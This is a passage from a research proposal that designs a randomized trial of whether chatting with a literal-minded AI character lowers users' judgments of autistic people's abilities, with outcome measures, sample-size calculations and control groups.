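A computer would assign each person to one of three groups. The first chats with one character who takes language literally, the second chats with four autistic characters who differ from one another, and the third reads a written primer about autism. All three activities should take the same time. The two chat groups should face the same situations and receive the same style of feedback, so that the main difference between them is who replies.

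The first group needs more than one version of the literal character, although each participant meets only one. Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that researchers who test a single example of a category can mistake the effect of its quirks for the effect of the category. If everyone met Julia and disliked her, nobody could tell whether the cause was her literalness or her choice of emojis. Half a dozen literal characters with different names, genders and interests would largely solve this.

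The main outcome would be how capable participants judge autistic people in general to be. The questions could follow Silverman's questions about blind people. Participants could rate, on the same seven-point scale, how autistic people compare with non-autistic people at understanding a colleague's email, learning a new job or running a team. Before the trial began, the researchers would register the average of these ratings as the main outcome. They should measure warmth separately.

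Brauer and Er-rafiy's range task would show whether users had noticed the variety. For a trait such as "understands what people mean", participants mark where they would place the average autistic person, the autistic person who has the trait most and the one who has it least. The distance between the highest and lowest marks measures perceived variety, and the mark for the average person shows whether participants' view of the average has changed.

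Users who lower their estimate of autistic people's ability may be correcting an error, such as the belief that all autistic people are geniuses. The trial should therefore include a question with a checkable answer. For example, it could ask how many autistic adults in 100 would understand "a chip on her shoulder" in an ordinary message. A separate survey of autistic adults could provide the real figure.

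Participants would answer these questions a week before the session, straight after it and a month later. The first questionnaire should also cover other groups, so that its purpose is less obvious. The last would show whether any lower opinion of autistic people persists. In the political experiment, the warmth towards Republicans had mostly gone after a week, and a lower opinion of autistic people that faded as quickly would be a much smaller problem.

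The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For a difference of 0.3,

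n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 174.2

so each group needs 175 people, and the three groups need 525.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | People in three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 (Silverman's first blindfold experiment) | 52 | 156 |
| 0.38 (her second) | 109 | 327 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 525 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 1,176 |

A target of 0.3 standard deviations is reasonable because a conversation will probably do less harm than a blindfold. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the group with the lower average would have a 58% chance of giving a lower rating than someone from the other group, instead of 50%. Existing experiments are much too small to detect this. With 15 people per group, as in NeuroWise, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of about one standard deviation or more. Manfredi (2026) planned a three-day experiment in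 which 70 white students would talk to a Black or a white avatar. With 35 students per group, a single comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations, and repeated measurements would make smaller differences detectable.

Three adjustments change the number of participants needed. If a fifth of them drop out before the last questionnaire, the researchers must recruit 219 per group to keep 175. Comparing every pair of groups gives three chances of a false positive, and using a stricter significance threshold to allow for this raises the 175 to 233. Taking participants' first answers into account lowers the number because it removes some of the variation between them. If first and later answers had a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the requirement would fall by 36%. With all three adjustments, the study would need about 187 people per group.

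Even a trial of this size could not prove that a literal character is harmless. With 175 people per group and no adjustment for their first answers, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations either way. If the trial found no difference between the groups, the character could still cause a small harm, which could matter if millions of people used such characters.

The primer group is also an imperfect baseline, because reading about autism can change opinions too. If the literal character and the primer lowered judged ability by the same amount, comparing the two groups would show no difference, even though both had an effect. A fourth group could chat with a character about pets, as in the political experiments. Adding these 175 people would be worth the money, though it would bring the trial to 700 before any adjustments.

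The trial should also check whether users learn to write more clearly, which is NeuroBridge's main task. A varied set of characters might keep users' opinions of autistic people from getting worse without making users' messages any clearer. To test this, users could rewrite a few ambiguous messages at the end of the trial, and autistic readers who did not know which group each writer was in could judge whether the new versions were clearer.

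Autistic people should help design the study as well as the characters. Park and colleagues argue that members of a group should help design any study of how accurately a model simulates that group. The researchers cannot correct any stereotype the literal character creates until participants have completed the final questionnaire, so some participants might think less of their autistic colleagues for a month. The researchers especially need autistic people's advice on whether to accept that risk.
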